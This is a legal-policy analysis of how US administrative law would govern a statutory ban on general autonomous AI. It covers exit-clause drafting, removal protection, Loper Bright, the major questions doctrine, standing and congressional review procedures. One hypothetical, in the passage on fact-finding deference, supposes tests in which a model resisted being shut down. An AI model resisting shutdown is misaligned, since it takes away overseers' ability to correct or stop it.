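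Roberts voted with Kagan, so only three of the four justices who had shown interest in a revival dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately to stress that the acceptable amount of discretion depends on how much power Congress confers, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Few powers would be larger than the power to end a ban on general autonomous AI, so wording the Court accepted for telephone subsidies might not be enough.

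### Three draft exit clauses

The table applies these cases to three hypothetical clauses. No court has ruled on anything quite like them, so the outcomes are predictions.

| Draft clause | Current test | Gorsuch's stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| "This ban ends when the Secretary considers it appropriate." | Doubtful | Invalid |
| "This ban ends when the Secretary finds that general autonomous AI is safe." | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
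| "This ban ends when the Secretary certifies that three independent laboratories have each run 3,000 test tasks with no more than two dangerous failures, as defined in this Act, and that no outside team obtained the model's weights in a year of attempts." | Valid | Probably valid |

A Secretary allowed to end the ban when "appropriate" could do so because the technology had become safe, because a rival country was catching up or because the economy needed a boost. This is close to the power in *Panama Refining*. The government's best defence would be that courts read such words in context. If Congress had stated that the ban existed to protect the public from AI that nobody could control, a judge could read "appropriate" as "appropriate given that purpose". Courts have upheld similarly loose powers, including the power to license broadcasters in the public interest. But licensing a broadcaster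 is a much smaller matter, and a drafter who wants the ban to end only for safety reasons has no reason to risk this wording.

The word "safe" at least identifies the relevant consideration, and it is about as specific as "requisite to protect the public health", which every justice accepted in *Whitman*. In the *Benzene* case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, so the clause would not make the ban permanent. But the Secretary would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as safe. Rehnquist thought Congress must make that choice, and Gorsuch would call it policy. Judges could also interpret the word differently from the agency, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

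When the conditions are measurable, Congress makes the policy judgements by choosing the tests and the pass marks. If it set a limit of one dangerous failure in 1,000 tasks, for instance, it would knowingly accept about a 6% chance that a system with twice that failure rate would pass any one laboratory's test. The weakness of this clause is practical, because its list of conditions could be out of date within a year. The Secretary would have to certify a system that met every condition even if a new test had just revealed an unlisted danger. Congress could reduce this problem by also requiring the Secretary to find no other serious danger. That requirement would probably survive the current test for delegation, because it could only delay the end of the ban and Congress would have set the main conditions itself.

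Drafters also have to choose between "the ban ends" and "the Secretary may end the ban". In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the president's power to cancel individual spending items in laws he had signed, because using it amounted to repealing parts of a statute. The Court distinguished *Field v. Clark*, in which the president had a duty to act once he found that a stated condition was met, and the condition depended on events after the law passed. An official who must end a ban when a stated condition is met is carrying out Congress's policy, but a power to end the ban for any reason looks more like repeal.

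If a court struck down the exit clause, it would have to decide whether the ban survived. The Supreme Court usually removes the invalid part of a statute and leaves the rest in force, so the ban would probably remain and only another act of Congress could end it. A developer facing prosecution would argue that Congress never intended a permanent ban. Congress can settle the question in advance by stating whether the ban should survive without its exit clause.

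### Should the courts demand more from Congress?

Supporters of a stricter doctrine start from the constitutional text, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. In *Gundy*, Gorsuch argued that the framers deliberately made it difficult to pass laws, to protect people from hasty laws and to give minorities a voice. If Congress can pass a vague statute and leave the rest to an agency, those protections do little. Vague statutes also make it easier for legislators to shift the blame, the motive that Majone described.

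Delegation is also hard to undo. In his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Gorsuch argued that Congress can give power away by a simple majority but may need enough votes to override a veto to get it back. Kavanaugh disputed this in his dissent in the tariff case. Either chamber can also block funding for what the executive is doing. This is a useful check on a programme that needs money every year, but it would do little after an official had ended an AI ban, because private companies would pay for the development.

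Critics of a stricter doctrine reply that modern government could not function under it. Kagan wrote in *Gundy* that if the registration law was unconstitutional, most of government was too. A strict doctrine would require more specific laws, which legislators find harder to agree on, so the country could be left with no ban, or with a ban and no workable way to end it.

They also doubt that judges can apply such a test consistently. Scalia wrote in 1989 that every law leaves some policy judgement to those who carry it out, so the dispute is over how much is too much, which courts are poorly placed to decide. Gorsuch's distinction between facts and policy is also open to Douglas's objection that experts make value judgements even when they classify test results.

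Scholars also dispute the historical evidence. The law professors Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argued in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021) that early Congresses delegated broadly and that the founding generation knew no nondelegation doctrine. Ilan Wurman replied that there is substantial evidence that it did. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more narrowly that no Supreme Court precedent would prevent the Court from striking down a delegation in future.

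For an AI ban, Rehnquist makes the stronger argument for strictness, because Congress can set an acceptable level of risk without knowing how to test for it. The critics are right that Congress should not have to prescribe the tests. The third draft clause is more likely than the second to survive a court challenge, but Congress could also keep the word "safe" and define it as a maximum level of risk. That would answer most of Rehnquist's objection and still let the agency update its testing methods.

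### Who controls the agency?

Supporters of an expert agency usually want its members to be able to resist political pressure. The traditional American safeguard was removal protection, a rule that the president may dismiss an official only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved it in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress then created dozens of commissions on the same model. Each had several members who served long, fixed terms, and the law often limited how many could come from one party.

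In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss officials who use it on the president's behalf, and that voters can then hold the president responsible for what those officials do.

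Roberts also doubted that independence produces government by experts, arguing that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch added that William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case, was a former congressman with close ties to the lumber industry who seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty. Humphrey's example shows that removal protection does not guarantee expertise, but it doesn't show that real experts would do as well without that protection.

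Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A president can get around a rule requiring members from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can end any fixed term early. After the dismissals, the FTC had two members left. Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies the ruling will probably bring under presidential control.

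An AI commission whose finding ends a ban would almost certainly have to be under the president's control too. In the closest precedent, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress had an official outside the president's control calculate the spending cuts needed to reduce the deficit, and the president had to order whatever cuts the official reported. The Court held that the official was exercising executive power, even though the work looked like accounting, because he had to interpret a law in order to carry it out. Certifying that an AI system meets a statutory standard also requires interpreting a law in order to carry it out.

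A president could therefore try to end the ban by dismissing commissioners who refused to certify that the technology was safe, or try to keep it by dismissing those who were about to certify. The Senate would have to confirm permanent replacements, which could slow the president down. Even so, the ruling undermines Majone's argument that agencies can make more credible promises than politicians, because developers would have to predict who will be president when their safety research is finished.

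The Court left some exceptions open. One may cover the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because it follows the tradition of national banks that early presidents did not fully control. An AI commission has no comparable history. On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official answer the accusations against her before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Court also declined to decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from being fired. Congress could try giving the decision to such a tribunal, but it is unclear whether the exception would cover a body that decides whether to lift a nationwide ban.

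A more secure option is an expert body that only investigates and reports. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and the Court has long treated gathering information for legislators as outside the president's exclusive control. Congress could protect such experts from dismissal by the president, but it would still have to pass a law to end the ban. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to change people's legal rights by a vote of one or both chambers alone.

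Private laboratories also employ experts whom the president cannot dismiss. In the telecommunications case, a private company prepared the figures behind the charges, and the Supreme Court accepted this because the commission could revise them and made the final decision. An AI statute could likewise require tests by outside laboratories, as long as an agency made the official finding. But if the agency chose and paid the laboratories, it could stop hiring those whose results it disliked. Congress would do better to set the selection rules itself and require the laboratories to publish their results.

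Government scientists may have less job security than they did. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist at Columbia University, noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court mentioned no exception for civil service protections. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that makes it easier to dismiss people from tens of thousands more government positions. A president might therefore be able to replace the people who run the safety tests as well as the commissioners who read the results.

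The wording of the exit clause therefore matters more. If the ban ends when the Secretary considers it appropriate, the president can in practice decide, because the president can replace a Secretary who disagrees. If the ban ends only when three named laboratories have reported specific results, a new Secretary still cannot lawfully certify results that do not exist. A court could cancel a false certificate if someone with the right to sue challenged it in time.

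## What did the Loper Bright decision change for such an agency?

From 1984 to 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear term in a statute, so an agency in charge of an AI ban would have won most arguments about what the statute meant. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the term means. Agencies still have wide freedom over facts and predictions, and over any choice that Congress has clearly given them. The ruling's effect on an exit clause therefore depends mostly on how Congress words the clause.

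### Chevron's two steps

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about an agency that had loosened a restriction by changing a definition. The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building or modifying a "stationary source" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a whole plant could count as one source. A company could then install a dirtier furnace without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the same plant.

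The Court upheld the EPA's definition with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If so, the agency's view made no difference. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Court later justified this by presuming that Congress would want the agency to resolve such ambiguities.

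An AI agency could have used the same test to narrow a ban. Suppose a statute forbids AI that can pursue goals "over long periods" without human direction. One secretary might read this as a day or more, and the next as a month or more. If judges found both readings reasonable, a system that can work alone for a week would be illegal under the first secretary and legal under the second, even though the statute had not changed.

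### The herring fishermen

The case that ended this rule was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. A 1976 law lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require boats to carry observers who collect data. It names three groups of vessels that must cover the cost, and the Atlantic herring fishermen who sued do not belong to any of them. In 2020 the agency aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain herring boats. If the government did not supply an observer, the owner had to hire one for up to $710 a day, which could cut the owner's annual returns by up to 20%. Two appeals courts upheld this requirement, and one said it was deferring to a reasonable reading of an unclear law.

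On 28 June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" when they review an agency's action. He reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passes it, and that judges must find that meaning even when the wording is obscure. Courts can therefore no longer accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. The Court did not decide whether the fishermen had to pay.

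Rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding, which protects many older regulations. A new AI agency would have no such rulings to rely on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the decision is likely to matter most in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016.

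A later secretary can no longer replace one reasonable reading of "long periods" with another. Once the courts have settled the meaning, only Congress can change it. Roberts counted this stability as an advantage, arguing that *Chevron* had let agencies change position as often as they liked. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested that claim against two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under *Chevron*. They found that agencies had seldom reversed their readings, so Roberts probably overstated the problem. For an AI ban, though, a single reversal could do irreversible harm.

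Stability also has a drawback. If a court decided that "long" means at least a month, and researchers then found that systems become dangerous after two days of unsupervised work, the agency would have to wait for Congress to tighten the definition.

### What agencies kept

Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute. Roberts described three ways to do this. Congress can let the agency define a term, let it fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In each case, judges decide how far the discretion extends and check that the agency has reasoned properly within those limits.

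One example in the Loper Bright opinion would suit an AI law well. Operators of nuclear facilities must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the statute directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that term by regulation. A judge who would have defined it differently must accept the commission's definition if it stays within the statute's limits.

An agency without such a power can still try to persuade the court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges give an agency's reading more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with what the agency has said before. If an AI agency defined "long periods" soon after the law passed and kept that definition for five years, it would carry more weight than one adopted the week a large developer asked for an exemption. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's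 End* (2025) reported that appeals courts already differed on how much weight *Skidmore* requires.

The Administrative Procedure Act still requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy. Judges overturn a finding of fact from a formal hearing only if substantial evidence doesn't support it. They overturn most other decisions only if they are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means badly reasoned. If an agency finds that a model resisted being shut down in 12 of 3,000 tests, a court will review the agency's support for that finding but won't run its own tests.

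### Who decides whether the ban covers a system?

Suppose a developer asks the agency to confirm that the ban does not cover its new system. In tests, the system did 60 of 100 kinds of office work as well as a trained person and worked for an average of five days before it needed instructions. The agency concludes that five days is not a long period and declares the system legal. An opponent with the right to sue then challenges the decision.

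The meaning of "long periods" is a question of law, so the court decides it without deferring to the agency. How long the system worked before it needed help is a question of fact, and the court will accept the agency's finding if adequate evidence supports it. But if the court decides that "long" means long enough to finish a substantial project, the court or the agency must still judge whether five days is enough. That judgment requires applying the statute to the facts, and it is unclear under *Loper Bright* which of them makes it.

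At the oral argument in the companion case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked about a product that lowers cholesterol and could be either a drug or a dietary supplement. She suggested that the definition of each category might be a legal question, while the agency might decide which category the product belongs to, since that depends on how the product works. Roman Martinez, the lawyer for the fishermen, broadly agreed but wanted courts to keep control of the legal question. He said that if a statute lets an agency choose red, blue or green, the agency makes that choice, but a court decides whether pink counts as red.

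Roberts discussed two cases from the 1940s in which the Court had deferred to agencies on mixed questions like this. One agency had decided that a railway was not a coal "producer", and another that newspaper sellers were "employees". Roberts accepted that deference could apply where a term was closely tied to the agency's fact-finding, but noted that the Court had been inconsistent. In a similar case it had rejected an official's view that a warehouse was not a "public utility" exempt from price controls.

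Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the distinction unworkable, because an agency that decides whether newspaper sellers are employees is also deciding what "employee" means. She has a point, because an agency's rulings on individual AI systems would become its working definition of "long periods". An agency can protect itself by recording its test results separately from its legal conclusion. If a court then rejects its reading of the law, the agency can apply the correct reading to the same results.

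Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty when it writes the definition:

| Definition of the banned AI | Who decides what "long" means | Who decides whether a system qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| It can pursue goals "over long periods" | The courts | The agency first, but a court may decide again |
| It can pursue goals "over long periods, as the Agency defines them by regulation" | The agency, within limits that courts enforce | The agency, if its evidence and reasoning are sound |
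| It can pursue goals "for more than 72 hours" | Congress | The agency, if its evidence and reasoning are sound |

The same choices arise when an agency finds that the condition for ending the whole ban has been met. If the statute ends the ban when AI is "safe", a court may have to decide whether that means safe from deliberate misuse as well as from systems that escape control. If the agency tested only for loss of control and the court held that "safe" includes misuse, the agency's finding would fail even if every test was accurate.

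Congress could let the agency define "safe," but then each new administration could adopt its own definition, which is the problem *Loper Bright* removed. Congress could avoid this by defining "safe" as a maximum level of risk, but it would also have to list the dangers that count and expressly let the agency choose the tests.

### Predictions that nobody can check

To end a ban, an agency must predict how AI will behave after testing, and judges defer most on predictions of this kind. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision that reactor licensing should assume permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain, but considered the uncertainty too small to affect the licensing of any one reactor. Justice Sandra Day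 O'Connor wrote that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its power reactors, so nobody has been able to check the commission's assumption. Judges therefore defer most on the questions with the weakest evidence, which are often the ones Weinberg called trans-scientific and doubted that scientific expertise could settle. A court that followed *Baltimore Gas* would probably accept an AI agency's prediction that a well-tested system will stay controllable after release, and would probably also accept the opposite prediction from a more cautious agency with the same test results.

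The agency still has to explain its decisions. Later that month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court reviewed a decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. It held that an agency needs the same quality of reasons to remove a rule as to adopt one. The regulators had concluded that automatic seatbelts might not work, but they had not explained why they didn't require airbags instead. By the same logic, an AI agency that ended a whole ban would have to explain why it had not first allowed only models that developers host themselves.

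The Court reaffirmed this deference a year after *Loper Bright*. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court faulted the board's environmental study for neglecting the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh explained that judges interpret statutes without deference but should defer substantially when an agency decides how much to study and which predictions to make. The case gives weaker support to an agency ending a ban, because the law on environmental studies requires the government only to consider the harm, while an exit clause would require it to find that the danger is low enough.

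### Does the major questions doctrine apply to lifting a ban?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine limited agencies even while *Chevron* was law. The Supreme Court recalled in *Loper Bright* that it had not expected Congress to confer extraordinary powers through "modest words" or "vague terms".

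The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency concluded that this could include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to reshape the country's electricity supply.

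In *Learning Resources* (2026), the government argued that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency included a power to tax them. The Court rejected this, also by six votes to three. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so the doctrine is less secure than one might infer from the result. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

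Both cases concerned new burdens on companies or consumers, but the Court has also applied this reasoning to agencies that removed obligations. This weakens any argument by a developer that the doctrine only protects people from new burdens and so does not apply to ending a ban, which restores a freedom. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), decided before the doctrine had its present name, the Court held that the Federal Communications Commission's power to "modify" the rules for telephone companies did not let it excuse most long-distance companies from filing their rates, because a change this fundamental was more than a modification. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that the Secretary of Education's power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not extend to canceling about $430 billion of debt.

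These precedents suggest that the doctrine would apply to ending an AI ban. If the statute had an express exit clause, the doctrine would rarely matter, because Congress would have clearly authorised the agency to end the ban, and the dispute would be over whether the conditions had been met. The doctrine would matter much more if an agency tried to end the ban through a lesser power, such as by raising a computing threshold until it covered no planned system. A court could reasonably find that Congress did not authorise the agency to end a national ban when it gave it the power to update a number.

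The doctrine can also limit how far an agency extends a ban. If officials read a prohibition on AI that can "deceive humans" as covering every chatbot on sale, companies would argue that Congress never clearly authorised closing a whole industry. Prison sentences make a broad ban more uncertain, because courts traditionally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the defendant, and the Court had never settled whether *Chevron* applied to such laws.

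### Who could take the agency to court?

Judges can correct an agency only if someone has the right to sue. A developer can easily show harm if the agency forbids it to release a product. A citizen who fears a catastrophe has more difficulty, because federal courts require a concrete and personal injury, and everyone shares this risk.

The Court applied this requirement two weeks before *Loper Bright*, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors who opposed abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decision to relax its restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Court ruled unanimously that they could not sue, because they did not prescribe the drug and the new rules required nothing of them. Opponents of lifting an AI ban could face the same obstacle.

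Stricter review may therefore help developers who think a ban has lasted too long more than it helps people who think it is ending too early. Congress can authorize citizens to sue, but it cannot waive the constitutional requirement that they show an injury. A competitor that would lose sales might meet that requirement, although its motive would be commercial.

If a court takes a year to overturn a mistaken decision to end the ban, its ruling may come too late, because developers could have released model weights in the meantime. Congress could postpone the end of the ban until the courts had decided any challenge filed within, say, 60 days.

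Old definitions have also become easier to challenge. Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) that the usual six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation first harms the plaintiff. A company founded in 2035 could therefore dispute a 2027 definition of general autonomous AI, unless Congress set a different time limit.

### How have agencies fared in court since 2024?

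Agencies have won less often in the lower courts since *Loper Bright*, but studies differ on the size of the drop, partly because they count different cases. Courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months, which gave researchers plenty to study early on.

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 71% of the time overall, and their success rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when the court applied *Chevron* than when it did not. The difference partly reflects the cases themselves, since judges may have avoided *Chevron* when an agency's reading was weak. At the Supreme Court, agencies won about as often without *Chevron* as with it, according to a 2008 study that the Congressional Research Service cites.

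The most direct evidence of change comes from Goodwin and Holm's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026), a study for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation. According to the Center's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, the study found that agencies won 57% of cases in the first fourteen months after the ruling, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*. Barnett and Walker's figures imply that agencies won a little over half the time when courts did not apply *Chevron*, so 57% is close to what one would expect without deference.

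In the newer study, an agency "wins" if the court accepts its reading of the statute that grants its powers, even if it loses the case for another reason. The legal test changed between the two periods, but challengers may also have brought bolder cases after *Loper Bright*, and a new administration took office in the middle of the fourteen months. The 13-point drop is therefore only a rough estimate of the ruling's effect.

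Early results for new regulations were much worse. Craig (2025) found that lower federal courts struck down new rules almost 84% of the time, but treated other agency actions, especially orders in individual cases, differently. Many of the rules would have been vulnerable under the old law too. If the pattern continued, an AI agency might be safer ruling on one system at a time than issuing a general rule about what the ban covers. But orders are usually more fact-dependent than rules, so calling a decision an order would not necessarily help the agency win more often.

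The Justice Department says appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, according to *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026). The department has an interest in saying so because it defends agencies in court, but its claim is consistent with a success rate of 57%.

The two sides in the policy debate draw opposite lessons from the decline in agencies' success rate in court. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that favours limited government, argues that the ruling was meant to lower this rate because agencies had been exceeding their powers. The success rate alone can't show whether courts are now correcting agencies' mistakes or making new ones, because that depends on which readings of the law were right.

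Differences between courts may matter as much as the official test. The Center for Progressive Reform found that judges had applied *Loper Bright* so differently that there was no real framework. *Deference Realities* (2026) recommends that researchers pay less attention to the wording of legal doctrines and more to courts' capacity, such as how many judges and clerks they have. A judge with two clerks and 4,000 pages of AI test results might rely heavily on the agency whatever the doctrine requires.

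### Does the ruling cripple AI regulation?

Kagan used AI as her main example of what could go wrong. At the oral argument, she asked Martinez to imagine an AI law with gaps, which she considered inevitable because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She thought Congress would want those gaps filled by people who understand AI and report to an elected president. Martinez replied that Congress should set the rules and could delegate some policy choices, but that courts must interpret the laws it writes. In her dissent, Kagan included AI regulation among the subjects on which she expects courts to play "a commanding role".

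The majority addressed the general concern about judges' technical expertise, though it did not discuss AI. Roberts wrote that Congress expects judges to handle technical statutes, as they did before 1984. The parties and outside experts explain the subject to them, and an agency's view can be especially informative when it rests on facts within its expertise. If Congress dislikes the result, it can amend the law.

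Some commentators find this unconvincing. Brookings' *As technology races forward* warns that the Court is establishing itself as the expert on AI, and quotes Justice Kagan's remark in another case that the justices "really don't know about these things".

The criticism is strongest for agencies that try to regulate AI under old statutes, because Congress could not have written suitable powers into them. An AI ban would be a new law, so its sponsors could include those powers from the start. They would not need to foresee every question, because Congress can authorise an agency to define a term without knowing which systems will be hard to classify.

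However, members of Congress who can't agree on a clear definition may find it just as hard to agree on an express grant of power to the agency. The majority's reply that Congress can amend the law is also weak for AI while Congress is divided.

Congress could try to restore *Chevron* for one statute by telling judges to accept any reasonable reading the AI agency gives it. Martinez told the justices that this would be unconstitutional because it would take a judicial power away from the courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court based its decision only on the Administrative Procedure Act and did not address the constitutional arguments, so it is uncertain whether such an instruction would be constitutional.

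Such a clause would suit people who mainly want the ban to keep up with the technology. People who mainly fear that the ban will be wrongly lifted have reason to be wary of the clause, because it would let the president's appointees loosen the ban by reinterpreting it. The Court's decision to let the president dismiss commissioners at will has strengthened Kagan's argument that agencies answer to an elected president, but it has weakened her argument that they supply independent expertise.

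## How can an agency recommend and a legislature ratify?

Courts can correct an agency that misreads the law, but they seldom overrule its judgement that a technology is safe enough. A legislature that wants a check on that judgement has to keep a vote for itself. It can require its own approval before the agency's decision takes effect, or let the decision stand unless members vote to block it. Congress has used both procedures for decades. It has almost never blocked a decision that the sitting president supported, so a law meant to prevent a prohibition from being wrongly lifted should require legislative approval.

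### Why Congress cannot simply cancel a decision

From the 1930s until 1983, the legislative veto let one or both chambers of Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a law.

The case that ended the legislative veto concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge ruled that deportation would cause him extreme hardship and suspended it. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a debate or a recorded vote. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the House stated only that it "does not approve the granting of permanent residence" to the six.

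Chadha won 7–2 in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which Congress can do only by legislating, so both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but worried about the ruling's breadth, because Congress had put the veto in "literally hundreds" of statutes. Justice Byron White, dissenting, called for more flexibility, according to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*. He feared that Congress would now have to delegate less or lose control of what it delegated.

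The Court struck down the veto and left the rest of the statute in force, so the executive kept its power to suspend deportations and Congress lost its check on that power. If an AI law's exit clause let an agency end the ban unless the House objected, a court would likewise strike down the House's veto and might leave the agency free to end the ban alone. A drafter should avoid such a clause, or at least state that the agency loses its power to end the ban if a court strikes down the veto.

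### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who starts it | Time for Congress or the EU legislators | What needs a vote | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINS Act (proposed) | An agency issues a major rule | 70 days in session | Approval | The rule has no effect |
| Trade fast track | The president submits a trade agreement | 90 days in session | Approval | The agreement has no effect |
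| Yucca Mountain | The president recommends the site and Nevada objects | 90 days in session | Approval | Nevada's objection stands |
| Congressional Review Act | An agency issues a rule | 60 working days to introduce a resolution | Rejection | The rule stands |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement that meets every standard | The president submits the agreement | 90 days in session | Rejection | The agreement takes effect |
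| Military base closures | A commission's list reaches Congress through the president | 45 days | Rejection | The bases close |
| EU computing threshold | The European Commission changes the threshold | 3 months, extendable to 6 | Rejection | The change takes effect |

Under the American procedures, Congress must pass a law to approve or reject a decision, and the president can veto that law. Members vote yes or no and cannot amend the decision itself.

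### Requiring approval

The REINS Act would apply the first procedure to every major rule, usually one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. Under the latest version, the U.S. Congress's *HR 142* (2025), a major rule would not take effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Members have introduced versions of the bill in every Congress since 2009. The House has passed several, but the Senate has not passed any, according to Ballotpedia's *House Judiciary's budget reconciliation bill considers REINS Act provisions*. The House passed one version in June 2023 by a vote of 221 to 210.

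The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, objects that the bill would let politics override scientific judgement. Agencies issue dozens of major rules a year, and Congress could not examine all of them carefully in the time allowed. This is a good objection to the bill but a weak one to a vote on ending an AI ban, because Congress might face such a vote only once in a decade. That vote would also concern how much risk to accept, which is partly a political question.

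Representative Kat Cammack's 2024 version of the REINS Act added an exemption for deregulatory actions. Under such an exemption, an agency would need a vote of Congress to impose an AI ban but might be able to end one without it. That suits the Act's supporters, who mostly fear too much regulation, but a drafter who copies the bill to guard against lifting a ban by mistake needs the reverse.

Congress has more experience with requiring approval for trade agreements. Since 1974 it has repeatedly passed temporary laws, known as fast track, that promise the president a prompt vote. Under the 2015 version, which lapsed in 2021, Congress set objectives for the negotiations, and the president had to notify it 90 days before starting talks and again 90 days before signing. The president then submitted the agreement with a bill to carry it out, and both chambers had to vote within 90 session days,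 without amendments or a filibuster.

Members can still influence a trade bill they may not amend, because the trade committees usually hold a practice session on a draft and suggest changes before the president submits the bill. An AI agency could likewise send committees a draft of its recommendation, so that members could point out gaps in the evidence while the agency still had time to fill them.

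A drafter can make a vote on the ban likely but cannot guarantee one, because the Constitution lets each chamber change its own rules, even those written into a statute. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House leadership. The House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable for a vote, and Congress approved the agreement only in October 2011, after further negotiations.

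### Allowing disapproval

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gave Congress a faster way to overturn an agency's rule by law. The agency must send each new rule to Congress, and members then have 60 working days to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. Opponents cannot filibuster it in the Senate, so a simple majority is enough. If the president signs it, the rule is void. According to Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, courts may not review what happens under the Act, and the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form".

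By 11 December 2025, presidents had signed 42 of these resolutions and vetoed 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Congress overrode none of the vetoes. Trump signed 38 of the 42, including 22 in 2025.

Nearly all the successful resolutions cancelled rules from an earlier administration. The American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks the Act, explains that presidents are very unlikely to sign a resolution against their own administration's rule. A new president's party usually also has to control both chambers for a resolution to pass.

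The Act would therefore give little protection against a mistaken decision to end an AI ban. If an agency ended the ban in a president's second year and the president supported the decision, he or she would veto any resolution against it. The next president would normally be too late to use the fast procedure, which covers only rules from about the last five months of the previous administration. In 2025 the cut-off date was 16 August 2024. By the time a president who supported the ban took office, developers could have released the weights of their models.

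Congress has also used the Act to end a ban. In January 2023 the Interior Department closed about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining for 20 years. Both chambers voted in April 2026 to cancel the moratorium, and Trump signed the resolution. The order was more than three years old, but agencies had not usually sent such orders to Congress, so the 60-day period had never started. Under the Act, the department now needs express permission from Congress to impose a similar moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

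In the same way, 51 senators, a majority of the House and a willing president could end an AI ban that existed only as an agency rule. The agency could not then bring the ban back, even if the first systems proved dangerous. Repealing a statutory ban would normally take 60 senators.

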